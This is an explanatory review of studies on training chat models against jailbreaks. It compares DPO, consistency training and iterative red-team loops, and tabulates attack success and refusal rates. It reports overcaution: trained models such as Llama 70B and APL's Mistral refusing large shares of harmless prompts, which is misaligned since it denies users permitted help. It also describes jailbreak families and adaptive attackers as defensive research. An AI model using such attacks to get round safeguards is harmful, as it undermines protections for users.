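Comparisons between sizes are less reliable because the team trained the large models with ten times the learning rate and a much larger batch. These settings may help explain why Llama 70B's refusals rose from 0.8% to 34.7% on OR-Bench's larger set of borderline prompts in the HPAI-BSC results. The model's estimated $d$ barely changed on the hard set and fell from 3.0 to 2.8 on the larger set. Llama 70B resisted unfamiliar attacks better mainly because it refused far more prompts of all kinds.

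The Llama 8B results support the method more strongly than the Qwen results do. Llama 8B resisted far more attacks without refusing more borderline prompts, while the Qwen models became somewhat safer and somewhat stricter, with little change in $d$.

The change in general ability depended on the kind of test. The average score on standard benchmarks hardly moved for any of the four models. On an open-ended version of MMLU, which scores an answer by its word overlap with the correct choice, Llama 70B fell from 0.726 to 0.038. It had probably not forgotten the material, since its other scores showed no similar drop. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues link the drop to its new tendency to refuse. On the same test, HPAI-BSC reports a slight fall for Qwen 7B, from 0.331 to 0.296, and almost no change for Qwen 72B. Llama 8B's score also hardly changed.

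Even Llama 8B lost its good balance when trained on enough examples. The team built larger datasets by adding prompts from other collections and applying the same attack styles. With 50,000 examples, Llama 8B refused up to 35% of the larger borderline set and 70% of the hard one. Qwen 72B's refusal rate stayed stable at every dataset size up to 100,000 examples.

### Why variety mattered less than expected

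If a model learns to recognise individual attacks, training it on more kinds should help it with new ones. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues trained models on one to six topics and on one to twelve styles. More variety lowered the attack success rate in some cases, but not significantly, and the number of training pairs mattered more.

A model that learns from a handful of attack styles to resist nine others has evidently learned something more general than a list of templates, but what it learned may not be about harm. Most of these attacks surround a request with text that ordinary users would seldom write, and a model could pass the test by refusing whenever it sees such text. One attack style might be enough to teach it to do this, so adding others would make little difference.

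Egida can't show which of these explanations is right, because it contains no harmless requests written in the attack styles. OR-Bench is a poor substitute, since its prompts sound toxic but don't imitate these attacks. Tests like OR-Bench can also miss a lot of over-refusal. In the WildJailbreak experiment with supervised fine-tuning, a model looked normal on XSTest even though it refused over half of the disguised harmless prompts.

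The team tried replacing between a quarter and all of the Egida pairs with safe, general preference data, and every mixture left the models less safe than Egida pairs alone. They therefore advise against mixing in safe data. That advice is too broad, because general preference data doesn't teach a model to answer harmless requests that look like attacks, and a comparison based on attack success will always favour a model that refuses too much.

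### How new the test attacks were

The nine test styles come from about three families of attack. Seven are variants of one attack, FuzzLLM, and one is DAN, a well-known role-play attack. The ninth comes from ReNeLLM, which also supplied two of the training styles, so the training and test sets share one family, though no styles.

Each style is also a fixed template that can be filled with any request. Templates make a large, controlled experiment possible, but a real attacker can change the wording after a refusal.

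The models may also have been trained on these attacks before Egida. Meta and Alibaba had already given them safety training, and several of the attacks were public by then. If either company included DAN in its own data, Egida would have strengthened existing protection against it rather than extended protection to a new attack. This is speculation, but it would help explain why the Llama models improved after so few examples.

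A less prepared model can respond very differently. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three failed attempts to use DPO on a small Brazilian-Portuguese chatbot that complied with harmful requests. In one attempt, the model ranked almost every training pair correctly but refused none of the 16 harmful requests kept out of training, though 16 is a small sample.

This can happen because the DPO loss measures only change relative to the starting model. Suppose the refusal in the worked pair had started with a log-probability of −60 instead of −20, while the harmful answer still started at −15. The same changes of +8 and −15 would give the same low loss, and DPO's accuracy measure would count the pair as correct. But the log-probabilities would now be −52 and −30, so the harmful answer would still be $e^{22}$, or about 3.6 billion, times as likely as the refusal. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* attributes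 the failure to a strong tendency to comply and a small dataset. Egida's models started much closer to refusing, since they already gave safe answers to between 53% and 77% of the test attacks before training.

The automatic judge, Llama Guard, is a smaller worry for the main result. It disagreed with the human raters often enough that differences of a few points mean little. But even if it missed half of the unsafe answers both before and after training, and raised no false alarms, Llama 8B's true attack success rate would have fallen from about 69% to about 8%, still a large improvement. Llama Guard had also vetted the preferred answers, so training may have pushed the models partly towards whatever it accepts. A different judge would be a useful check.

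### Holding back one thing at a time

Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Not Universal*, separated the target of an attack from its strategy. They built 43,961 prompts in English and Portuguese meant to elicit hate speech against 16 minority groups. A language model wrote every prompt by combining an example of hate speech, a fictional or professional setting, and one of four attack strategies.

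Chat models from several companies protected the groups very unevenly, so whatever they had learned about hate speech did not apply equally to every target. Qwen 3 32B resisted 31% of the attacks aimed at Black people but only 8% of those aimed at people with physical disabilities. Its standard deviation across groups was 0.062, compared with 0.004 for the smallest Qwen 3 model. The smallest model resisted only 2% of attacks overall, which left little room for differences between groups. The 32-billion-parameter model resisted 16% on average, so unevenness increased by a larger factor than protection did.

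Brito and colleagues then used DPO to train a one-billion-parameter Llama model, with its own unsafe answers as the rejected responses and Gemini's refusals to the same prompts as the preferred ones. In one experiment, they removed every prompt about Native Americans from the training data, and the attack success rate on those prompts still fell from 68% to 27%. In another, they removed the strategy that presents hate speech as an exercise in logic, to which the model had been most vulnerable. That strategy's success rate still fell from 94% to 61%.

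In the bell-curve model, where the attack success rate is $\Phi(t-d)$, protection carried over about as well to the new strategy as to the new group. The success rate fell from 94% to 61% for the new strategy, a change of about 1.3 in $t-d$, and from 68% to 27% for the new group, a change of about 1.1. But the new strategy started from a much higher success rate, so it still worked more often than not.

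The judging was better than Egida's. Three language models voted on each answer, and their majority matched human labels 90.5% of the time on a sample of 2,112. But the experiments are narrower. All the prompts concern hate speech and come from the same text generator, so a model might recognise that generator's patterns. Brito and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no harmless prompts to measure over-refusal, so it is unclear whether the model became more discerning, stricter, or both.

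### Other tests under preference training

Many studies train on one collection of prompts and test on another. This is a weaker test than leaving out a whole family of attacks, because a prompt from another collection can still use a familiar attack. *From Threat to Tool* (2025) uses language-model attacks to create preference data, then trains with SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model. It reports low rates of harmful answers on prompts both like and unlike those in training. Models trained on some competing datasets did almost as well on the familiar prompts, with one giving harmful answers to only 0.46%, but did much worse on the others, so testing only on familiar prompts can overstate protection.

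The same caution applies to Hu and colleagues, who drew their preference-training prompts from WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests and tested on the twenty kinds of rewriting in SORRY-Bench. The two collections may well share attack types, even though they have different authors. In addition, most of the improvement in Llama 2 7B came from supervised training on written reasoning, before preference training began.

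The table compares what these studies changed and what stayed the same.

| Study and model | Preference method | What was new in the test | What may have been familiar | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | Topics and attack styles | Another variant from one attack family | 34.7% → 3.8% |
| Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 7B | DPO | Topics and attack styles | Another variant from one attack family | 47.1% → 32.2% |
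| Brito and colleagues, Llama 1B | DPO | Target group | All four strategies, hate speech | 68% → 27% |
| Brito and colleagues, Llama 1B | DPO | Attack strategy | Target groups, hate speech | 94% → 61% |
| Hu and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | Alignment-Weighted DPO after supervised training | Prompt collection | Attack types | 7.6% → 3.4% |

In the critics' studies, plain DPO gave Llama 3 8B no protection against multi-turn attacks and made Mistral 7B more vulnerable to an optimised suffix. These are failures of preference training itself on unfamiliar forms of attack, and they are hard to explain as chance results from one dataset.

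Some researchers think the difficulty of an attack matters as much as its family. *RAPO* (2026) argues that a reasoning model stays safe only if its safety reasoning is adequate for the attack's complexity. It trains models through preference optimisation to adapt that reasoning to the risk, and claims protection against attacks of varying complexity. On this view, a test of simple unfamiliar attacks could overstate how far protection extends.

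### When the attacker moves after the defender

Three studies give reasons to doubt that protection extends to attacks absent from the data. Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, found that tuning a model to refuse some categories of prompt did not protect it against most others. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, reported that combined attacks can defeat a model whose defences mostly hold against each attack alone. Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, concluded that fixed test sets understate the risk from attackers who adapt.

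The evidence about combinations comes from one model and 70 prompts, so the exact rates deserve little weight. That model and the ones Shamsi and colleagues tested had also gone through several kinds of safety training, so the findings are better evidence about safety training in general than about preference pairs.

The weakness of fixed tests follows partly from arithmetic. If $s(a)$ is the success rate of attack $a$ in a test set with $n$ attacks, a typical report gives the average, while an attacker who can try them all will settle on the best:

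$$\text{reported rate}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{a} s(a),\qquad \text{attacker's rate}\ge \max_a s(a).$$

If eight of nine attacks always fail and the ninth works 34% of the time, the average success rate is 3.8%, the same as Llama 8B's result on Egida. But anyone who finds the ninth attack succeeds about a third of the time, so the figure of around 5% for Egida's most successful style is more reassuring than the average. An attacker's success rate can also exceed the highest measured rate, because attackers can use attacks outside the test set.

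Fixed tests also become weaker as they age. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that researchers often reuse prompts that worked against earlier models. Developers may since have trained on those prompts or similar ones, so a low attack success rate may mean only that the attacks are out of date. In the paper's own tests, attacks adapted to each defence fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences. The paper judges current practice to be worse than that of adversarial machine learning research a decade ago, when strong adaptive attacks were already the expected test.

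The 12 defences work in different ways, so this result isn't specific to preference training either. But it puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims protection on the basis of a fixed test. A result like Egida's shows that someone who copies an old attack from the internet will probably fail against Llama 8B. Many attackers do no more than that, and stopping them is worthwhile, but the result is little evidence that the model would withstand someone prepared to spend a day on the problem.

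### Why the results can all be true

The bell-curve model can account for most of this disagreement. Let an attack lower the harm score that a model gives to a harmful request by an amount $g$, for "gap". The attack success rate then becomes

$$\Phi\big(t-(d-g)\big).$$

A plain request has $g=0$, and a better disguise has a larger $g$. Suppose $d=3$ and $t=1$ initially, and two different attacks each have $g=1$, with effects that add up when an attacker combines them. An adaptive attacker who keeps searching finds a disguise with $g=3$. Training can then make the model either stricter, by lowering $t$ to 0, or more discerning, by raising $d$ to 4.

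| Test | Before training | Stricter model | More discerning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| One attack | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Two attacks combined | 50% | 16% | 16% |
| Adaptive attacker | 84% | 50% | 50% |
| Refusals of harmless prompts | 16% | 50% | 16% |

These numbers are invented, but they resemble the published pattern. Training cuts the success rate of an unfamiliar attack by seven-eighths, and each attack usually fails alone, but a determined attacker who combines the two still succeeds half the time. The same model can therefore look safe on a fixed test and unsafe on an adaptive one.

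The stricter model and the more discerning one have the same attack success rate on every row and differ only on harmless prompts. Llama 70B's results on Egida look much like the stricter model's, and Llama 8B's look more like the discerning model's.

Pattern matching, in which a model learns only to recognise particular disguises, would reduce $g$ for those attacks and leave it unchanged for all others. DPO's failure on multi-turn attacks fits this description, as does mismatched generalisation more broadly. A single round of training could easily have all three effects, making the model a little stricter, a little better at recognising harm and much better at recognising the attacks in its data. Which effect is largest would then depend on the starting model and on how closely the test attacks resemble the training ones.

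Some results still have no common explanation. Nobody knows why the same method worked much better on Llama than on Qwen, or why DPO should make a model more vulnerable to suffix attacks. Treating the gaps as additive is also a simplification, because real attacks can interfere with each other, and their effects may multiply.

### An experiment to separate broad learning from pattern matching

The cleanest starting point would be a model whose developers have published all its training data, so that researchers could check which attacks it had been trained on. The model would first need some supervised training on plain refusals, since DPO may have no effect on a model that never refuses.

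People who take no part in the training should then sort the attacks into perhaps eight families by how they work, not by dataset or tool name, so that related attacks such as the ReNeLLM variants stay together. To select requests, the researchers could borrow a filter from *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), which uses a different kind of training. The filter keeps only requests that the model refuses when they are stated plainly but answers when they are disguised. Any later failure must then come from the disguise, because the model already refuses the plain request.

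Every copy of the model would receive the same number of preference pairs and the same mixture of harmful and harmless prompts:

- a plain copy would see no disguised prompts;
- a full copy would see all eight families;
- eight other copies would each miss one family.

The test for each of the eight would use both harmful and harmless requests disguised in the style of the missing family. Half would concern familiar topics and half new ones, which separates the effect of topic from that of disguise. For each family, the researchers could estimate $d$ from the two error rates and calculate

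$$T=\frac{d_{\text{missing}}-d_{\text{plain}}}{d_{\text{full}}-d_{\text{plain}}}.$$

Here $d_{\text{missing}}$ is the value of $d$ for the copy that never saw the family, and $d_{\text{plain}}$ and $d_{\text{full}}$ are the values for the plain and full copies on the same prompts. If these values are 3.1, 1.5 and 3.5, then $T=0.8$, which means the copy gained four-fifths of the benefit of training on the family without seeing it. Values near 1 for most families would be strong evidence of broad learning, and values near 0 would point to pattern matching. A model that only became stricter would gain nothing, because $d$ takes over-refusal into account. If the full copy hardly beats the plain one, $T$ is meaningless, and the result shows instead that training on disguised prompts didn't work.

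I expect protection against attacks absent from the data to vary by attack family. It is probably high for different kinds of role-play and low for multi-turn attacks, but no published experiment provides the data to show this.

Finally, attackers would get an equal budget of attempts against each copy. Some attackers should be skilled people, and others could be automated. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained one such automated attacker together with its defender in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, and they recommend it for probing other models. Researchers would plot the share of requests that each copy had answered unsafely against the number of attempts. If the full copy takes 500 attempts to break and the plain one takes 20, training has made attacks much harder, even if both eventually fail. If both break after about 20, training would offer little protection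 against determined attackers, even with a high $T$ on fixed attacks.

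## Who should write the answers, and whether to keep renewing them

When a new attack succeeds against a chatbot, the developer can turn the failures into preference pairs and retrain the model on them. A stronger model can write the safe answers for those pairs, which is quick and gives the developer answers to store and reuse for years. The model being trained can also write them itself, and these are called on-policy answers. The developer has to generate and label on-policy answers again whenever the model changes, so they are worth the extra work only if they make the model safer.

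### One model's answers or several models'

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, tested how much the source of the answers matters. They fine-tuned six open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples, then trained each with DPO on 10,000 prompts from the Safe RLHF project. The prompts stayed the same throughout, and only the answers changed:

- own answers, where the model wrote several and a reward model picked the best and worst;
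- pooled answers, where eleven models including GPT-4o wrote them and a reward model picked the best and worst;
- human-labelled pairs from the original dataset;
- GPT-4o pairs, where GPT-4o's answer always counted as preferred and the model's own as rejected.

The table gives attack success rates on 100 requests from AdvBench, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Model | Own answers | Pooled answers | Human-labelled pairs | GPT-4o pairs |
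|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10% | 25% | 22% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 30% | 27% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 1% | 4% | 4% | 30% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 3% | 5% | 25% | 52% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 27% | 30% | 35% | 66% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29% | 39% | 41% | 66% |

The GPT-4o pairs did worst in every row. Replacing GPT-4o with a larger open model, or with the dataset's own preferred answers, made little difference on average.

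But these pairs differ from the others in more than who wrote them, because nobody checked that GPT-4o's answer was safer than the model's own. After 50,000 safety examples, the model's answer may often have been safe too, in which case the pair taught it only to prefer GPT-4o's writing style. Egida also used safe answers that the model hadn't written, but only where the model's own answer was unsafe, and its pairs worked well on Llama 3.1 8B.

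Comparing a model's own answers with pooled ones is fairer, because a reward model chose both answers in every pair. All six models still did better with their own answers, by about 8 points on average. But three of the gaps were only 2 or 3 points, which could easily be chance with 100 prompts.

The choice of judge matters here too. Wang and colleagues also measured attack success by searching for stock refusal phrases. By that measure, the pooled answers did better for five models and tied for the sixth. Mistral 7B v0.3 trained on its own answers had an attack success rate of 68% by keyword search but 3% when GPT-4o was the judge. Keyword searches are cruder, and this model probably declined in its own words. Models trained on the pooled answers seem to have learned more stock refusals, whether or not they became safer.

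### Why an easy distinction misleads DPO

To find out why borrowed answers did badly, the team trained a simple linear classifier to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. It separated the GPT-4o pairs almost perfectly, but its scores for preferred and rejected answers overlapped much more when the model had written both. The DPO loss dropped to nearly zero within a few steps on the GPT-4o pairs and fell slowly on the model's own.

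The DPO formula shows how a low loss can go with little learning about safety. Suppose that GPT-4o's answers all share a manner of writing that the chatbot lacks. Training makes that manner likelier and the chatbot's own less likely, for a combined shift of 46 in log-probability. With $\beta=0.1$, the margin is 4.6 and the weight on the pair is

$$\sigma(-4.6)\approx 0.01,$$

a fiftieth of its starting value of 0.5. The model has learned nothing about why it should withhold a home address, but DPO has almost stopped correcting it. If the chatbot had written both answers, most of the style would be common to them and would cancel out of the margin, so training would have to find some other difference.

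Pairs can also be too difficult. Across the six models and the datasets, attack success was lowest when the pairs were moderately difficult for the classifier to separate. In the hardest pairs, the two answers may hardly differ in safety, or their labels may contradict one another. For example, both answers were usually safe in AIDSAFE's first set of DPO pairs, which caused severe over-refusal.

The explanation is plausible but unproven, because the datasets that were easiest to separate were also the ones with unchecked labels. The team looked for the misleading cue in pairs that contrasted the dataset's preferred answers with the model's own. Matching the two sides' average length changed attack success from 51% to 49%, removing odd formatting raised it to 60%, and pairing answers of equal relevance gave 53%. The model was therefore not simply picking up one of these cues.

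Ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the problem, because each model's average score on five tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within about 2 points whichever pairs it had trained on. The study did not measure over-refusal, so the models trained on their own answers may have been stricter as well as more discerning.

### Where rejected answers come from

A model that is already fairly safe writes few harmful answers to use as rejected examples, so some developers add synthetic ones, as in *From Threat to Tool*. But a synthetic answer has to be one the chatbot might plausibly write. If its log-probability starts at −200 and training lowers it to −223, while the refusal's stays the same, the margin is $0.1\times 23=2.3$ and the loss is about 0.10, as in the worked DPO example. But the chatbot would never have written that answer, so its behaviour may not have changed. Using the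 model's own failures avoids this problem, because those are answers it did write.

### Teaching a model to ignore the disguise

Consistency training gets its safe answers from the model itself. If a chatbot refuses to give out an address when someone asks plainly, developers can train it to respond the same way when the request arrives inside a detective story. In the version that *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* recommends against jailbreaks, the current model first answers the plain request $x$. Training then lowers

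$$-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid \tilde{x}),$$

where $y$ is that answer and $\tilde{x}$ is the disguised request. This is supervised fine-tuning, and it can only spread behaviour that the model already has. A model that gave out the address on a plain request would learn to give it out under a disguise too.

The paper calls an answer stale if an older model wrote it. Stale answers can follow a policy that the developer has since dropped. For example, stored blanket refusals would work against a company that now wants its chatbot to give general information about crime. An older model may also write worse answers.

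To test this, the researchers repeated the training with answers from the previous generation of models. They also trained a version with DPO, using the answer to the plain request as the preferred response and the model's own answer to the disguised request as the rejected one. The last column of the table uses the two columns before it to estimate $d$, which measures how well a model separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

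| Model and training | Attack success rate, ClearHarm | Attack success rate, WildGuardTest | Refuses disguised harmless prompts | Estimated $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, before | 67.8% | 47.2% | 1.9% | 2.1 |
| Supervised, stale answers | 11.2% | 13.9% | 12.5% | 2.2 |
| Supervised, fresh answers | 2.9% | 8.4% | 26.9% | 2.0 |
| DPO, fresh answers | 3.5% | 8.1% | 36.2% | 1.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B, before | 76.4% | 55.5% | 2.9% | 1.8 |
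| Supervised, stale answers | 6.1% | 17.4% | 30.1% | 1.5 |
| Supervised, fresh answers | 11.0% | 18.4% | 10.6% | 2.1 |
| DPO, fresh answers | 5.6% | 14.1% | 23.8% | 1.8 |

Fresh answers have no consistent advantage here. They caused far fewer needless refusals than stale ones for Gemma, but about twice as many for Gemini. DPO did at least as well as fresh supervised training on WildGuardTest, but it led to more refusals for both models. On that test, the estimated $d$ barely changed for Gemini, so the training mostly made it stricter. On ClearHarm, both models also got better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

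The researchers left out harmless prompts that look like attacks so they could compare the methods in isolation. They expect that adding such prompts would reduce the refusals, and WildJailbreak's supervised experiment suggests they are right.

Training on stale answers slightly lowered general knowledge, with MMLU scores 0.5 to 1.6 points lower than after training on fresh ones. The loss was much larger in a separate experiment on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistakes, where the stale answers came from the much older GPT-3.5. Gemini's MMLU score fell from 90.3% to 66.4% after training on those answers, but only to 89.1% after training on its own. So the quality of another model's answers probably matters more than their age, and a capable recent model may be a good source.

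### Correcting answers as the model writes them

Even a fresh answer goes stale during training, because the model changes with every step. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, therefore have the model write a new answer to the disguised request at each step. A frozen copy of the starting model sees only the plain request and rates every token $y_t$ of that answer. The difference for one token is

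$$\delta_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},\tilde{x})-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t},x),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. If the chatbot opens with a cheerful agreement that has a log-probability of −0.5, and the frozen copy gives that opening −9, then $\delta_t$ is 8.5 and training makes the opening less likely. The model gets corrections on the mistakes it is currently making. The method uses neither preference pairs nor supervised fine-tuning.

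For jailbreaks, the team trained on only 100 harmful requests, each with a role-play disguise. On similar disguises whose wording stayed fixed, the on-policy and offline versions both reduced attack success almost to zero. In a harder test, the attacker was another language model, trained separately against each defended model. It had up to 40 attempts at each of 83 requests, and an attack counted as successful if any attempt worked. The table also gives scores for science questions (GPQA), mathematics (MATH-500) and instruction following (IFEval).

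| Model and training | Adaptive attack success rate | GPQA | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B, before | 95% | 40.9% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| Offline, supervised | 16.9% | 39.4% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
| On-policy | 0% | 43.4% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B, before | 100% | 57.1% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| Offline, supervised | 12.0% | 16.7% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
| On-policy | 1.2% | 37.9% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
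| gpt-oss-20b, before | 94% | 62.6% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
| Offline, supervised | 0% | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| On-policy | 0% | 57.6% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

The paper gives conflicting figures for the offline version's resistance to adaptive attacks, and those above come from its detailed results. Whichever figures are used, the on-policy version resisted these attacks very well for so little data. But "minimal" understates the damage, since Qwen 3 8B lost about 19 points on science questions and 22 on mathematics, and Qwen 3 4B lost 16 on instruction following.

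The offline version did worse still, but the team trained it with a learning rate ten times as high, which may explain some of the difference. Its 0% on gpt-oss-20b means little, because a model that solves only 7% of the mathematics problems may be unable to write a convincing harmful answer. The results don't include over-refusal rates for these models.

Han and colleagues did not compare their method with DPO, so they haven't shown that it beats preference training on equally fresh answers. The attacker adapted to each model, but it began with examples of the same kind of role-play used in training, so an attacker with a different starting point might do better.

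### Attack, label, retrain, repeat

Developers can renew preference pairs in the same spirit, though less often. A typical round has five steps:

1. An attacker model rewrites known harmful requests, and the chatbot answers them.
2. A judge finds the rewritten requests that drew unsafe answers.
3. A program pairs a safer answer to each of these requests with an unsafe one.
4. The chatbot trains on the new pairs.
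5. The attacker trains on the requests that worked, and the next round begins against the updated chatbot.

DPO gives little weight to pairs the model has already learned, so adding new failures keeps training focused on what the model still gets wrong.

*Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) develops one version, called APL. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (Saha, Halder and colleagues, 2026) describes another, called Self-MOA. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extends the repairs to the reward model. The three differ in which parts of the process they renew.

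| Method | Attacker | Judge | Source of preferred answers | What it trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APL | A copy of the chatbot's starting model | The chatbot's own probabilities | Bai and colleagues' existing data | Attacker and chatbot |
| Self-MOA | Two models that rewrite prompts | Separate models for safety and helpfulness | The current chatbot | Attackers and chatbot |
| ARES | Two 8-billion-parameter models | A language model, alongside the reward model | The attacker | Reward model, then chatbot |

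### Renewing the prompts in APL

APL keeps the old answers and renews only the prompts. In each of 30 rounds, the attacker writes eight new versions of each of 1,024 red-team prompts. The program selects the version that most favours the recorded rejected answer over the preferred one, after adjusting for how the starting model responds. DPO then trains the chatbot on that version with the original two answers.

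No outside judge is needed, but an attack can count even if the chatbot never writes the harmful answer. The preferred answers also come from the collection in which the McGill and Mila audit found that only about one in eight declined properly.

The table shows results for Mistral 7B. The fixed-attacker version also rewrites prompts but never trains the attacker.

| Version of Mistral 7B | Attack success rate, direct requests | Attack success rate, optimised suffix | Refuses safe XSTest prompts |
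|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3% | 67.5% | 20.0% |
| DPO, fixed prompts | 32.5% | 58.8% | 29.3% |
| Fixed attacker | 31.3% | 55.0% | 31.6% |
| APL | 11.3% | 41.3% | 40.9% |

Training the attacker raised the estimated $d$ on direct requests from 0.7 for the original model to 1.4 for APL. On suffix attacks, $d$ stayed near 0.4. APL resisted those attacks better mainly because it refused more prompts of every kind, including two in five safe ones. The MT-Bench score for general conversation fell only from 6.78 to 6.59, so that benchmark did not capture most of the loss in helpfulness.

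Gains per round were small and eventually stopped. By round 25, GPT-4o judged the trained model's answers less harmful than the original's 83.3% of the time, up from 50%, an average gain of 1.3 percentage points a round. The rate levelled off at 71.7% around round 15 with fixed prompts, and at 80% with the fixed attacker.

The last comparison used only 60 prompts, so APL's lead over the fixed attacker is two prompts. Its best result also depended on the adjustment setting, which Wang and colleagues chose from six values. The values on either side of the best one both gave 71.7%, below the fixed attacker. The attack success rates are better evidence that renewing the attacks helps, but the benefit may be less steady than the 25-round climb suggests.

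APL also helped less with a model that was already strict. Llama 3 8B refused 44.0% of the safe prompts before training and 45.6% afterwards, and its attack success rate on direct requests fell only from 7.5% to 6.3%.

### Renewing the answers in Self-MOA

Self-MOA renews the answers as well. The chatbot writes several responses to each attack, and one model scores them for safety and another for helpfulness. The program marks the more helpful response in a pair as preferred, then passes the safety scores to a variant of DPO that gives safety 99% of the weight. Training starts again whenever about 1,000 new pairs have accumulated.

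Saha and colleagues tested this on four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters after removing their existing safety training. Safety improved by 41.2% on a group of attack datasets and by 35.0% on a larger benchmark, and the models remained helpful. The same training algorithm with about 70,000 human-supervised examples did 17.1% and 12.3% worse, respectively.

Self-MOA needed as little as one-eleventh of that data, or roughly 6,400 pairs. If all four models needed about that many, the first gain averages about 6 percentage points per 1,000 pairs. Early rounds probably contributed more than later ones, as they did in APL.

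These gains would likely be smaller for a developer who kept the original safety training. The term "weak supervision" also understates the help the small models received. The safety judge has 8 billion parameters and the helpfulness judge 13 billion, so much of the knowledge about harm came from models several times larger. The experiment is better evidence that automatic judges can replace human labels than that small models can become safe without a stronger model to teach them.

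### Repairing the reward model in ARES

If a reward model shares a chatbot's weakness, training the chatbot on its scores can make that weakness worse. Suppose a chatbot gives out a home address because the request claims to come from a delivery company. If the reward model gives that answer a 2 and a refusal a 1, reinforcement learning will push the chatbot further towards giving out addresses.

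Liang and colleagues look for this situation directly. For every attack, their attacker also writes a harmful answer and a safe one, so that they can test the reward model even when the chatbot behaves well. They sort the failures by which component went wrong:

| Chatbot's answer | Reward model's judgement | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Scores the attacker's harmful answer highly | Reward model |
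| Harmful | Correctly gives it a low score | Chatbot |
| Harmful | Wrongly gives it a high score | Both |

The reward model trains first, on its own mistakes, general helpfulness data and examples meant to prevent over-refusal. In the delivery case, the repaired reward model might score the refusal 2 and the address −1. The chatbot then trains against this reward model, on the prompts it had answered harmfully and on similar general data.

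The team applied ARES to Qwen 3 1.7B and reports substantially better safety without loss of ability or more over-refusal. One of the rival methods used the same two-stage repair with an existing safety dataset, so comparing it with ARES is a good test of whether finding new failures is worth the effort. ARES runs a discovery phase and then a repair phase, so its results measure the whole cycle and not the gain from each round. Of the three methods, only ARES corrects errors in the reward model.

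### What the attacker cannot find

All three methods can fix only the failures that their attackers find and their judges recognise. The risk of missing failures is greatest when the attacker and the chatbot are closely related, because models with similar training may overlook the same languages or forms of deception. In APL, the attacker and the chatbot begin as the same model. In ARES, the chatbot, the reward model and one of the two attackers all come from the Qwen 3 family.

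Suppose a chatbot has 100 weaknesses and its attacker can find 60 of them. If each round repairs half of those the attacker can still find, about 4 of the 60 remain after four rounds. The developer sees a 94% fall in the weaknesses the attacker can find. But the attacker could never find the other 40, so an outsider would still find 44, and further rounds would hardly help.

APL's results suggest that the overlap is partial but does some harm. The trained model resisted suffix attacks better than the original did, even though its attacker did not produce them. Some of what it learned therefore applied beyond its attacker's methods, though most of that gain came from refusing more. Self-MOA and ARES also use outside benchmarks, but fixed sets of prompts can't show what a new attacker would find.

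Researchers could test this by running the same loop on three copies of a chatbot, with equal numbers of rounds and preference pairs. One copy would face an attacker built from its own starting model, another an attacker from an unrelated developer, and the third a team of people. A fourth copy would train once on a fixed dataset of the same total size. The same judges would label the answers for all four, so that only the attacks differed.

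After every round, red-teamers who had no part in the training would attack each copy of the chatbot the same number of times, without knowing which copy they faced. People with relevant expertise would check the successful attacks, because an automatic judge could also share the chatbot's blind spots. Testing each copy on harmless prompts in the same styles would show whether it was getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or only refusing more often.

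If the outsiders' success rate fell as fast as the internal attacker's, shared blind spots would be a minor concern. If the internal rate fell to 5% while the outsiders still succeeded 40% of the time, the loop would mostly be fixing weaknesses that its own attacker could find. If that gap appeared only for the copy trained against a related model, the remedy would be fairly easy, since the developer could use someone else's model as the attacker.
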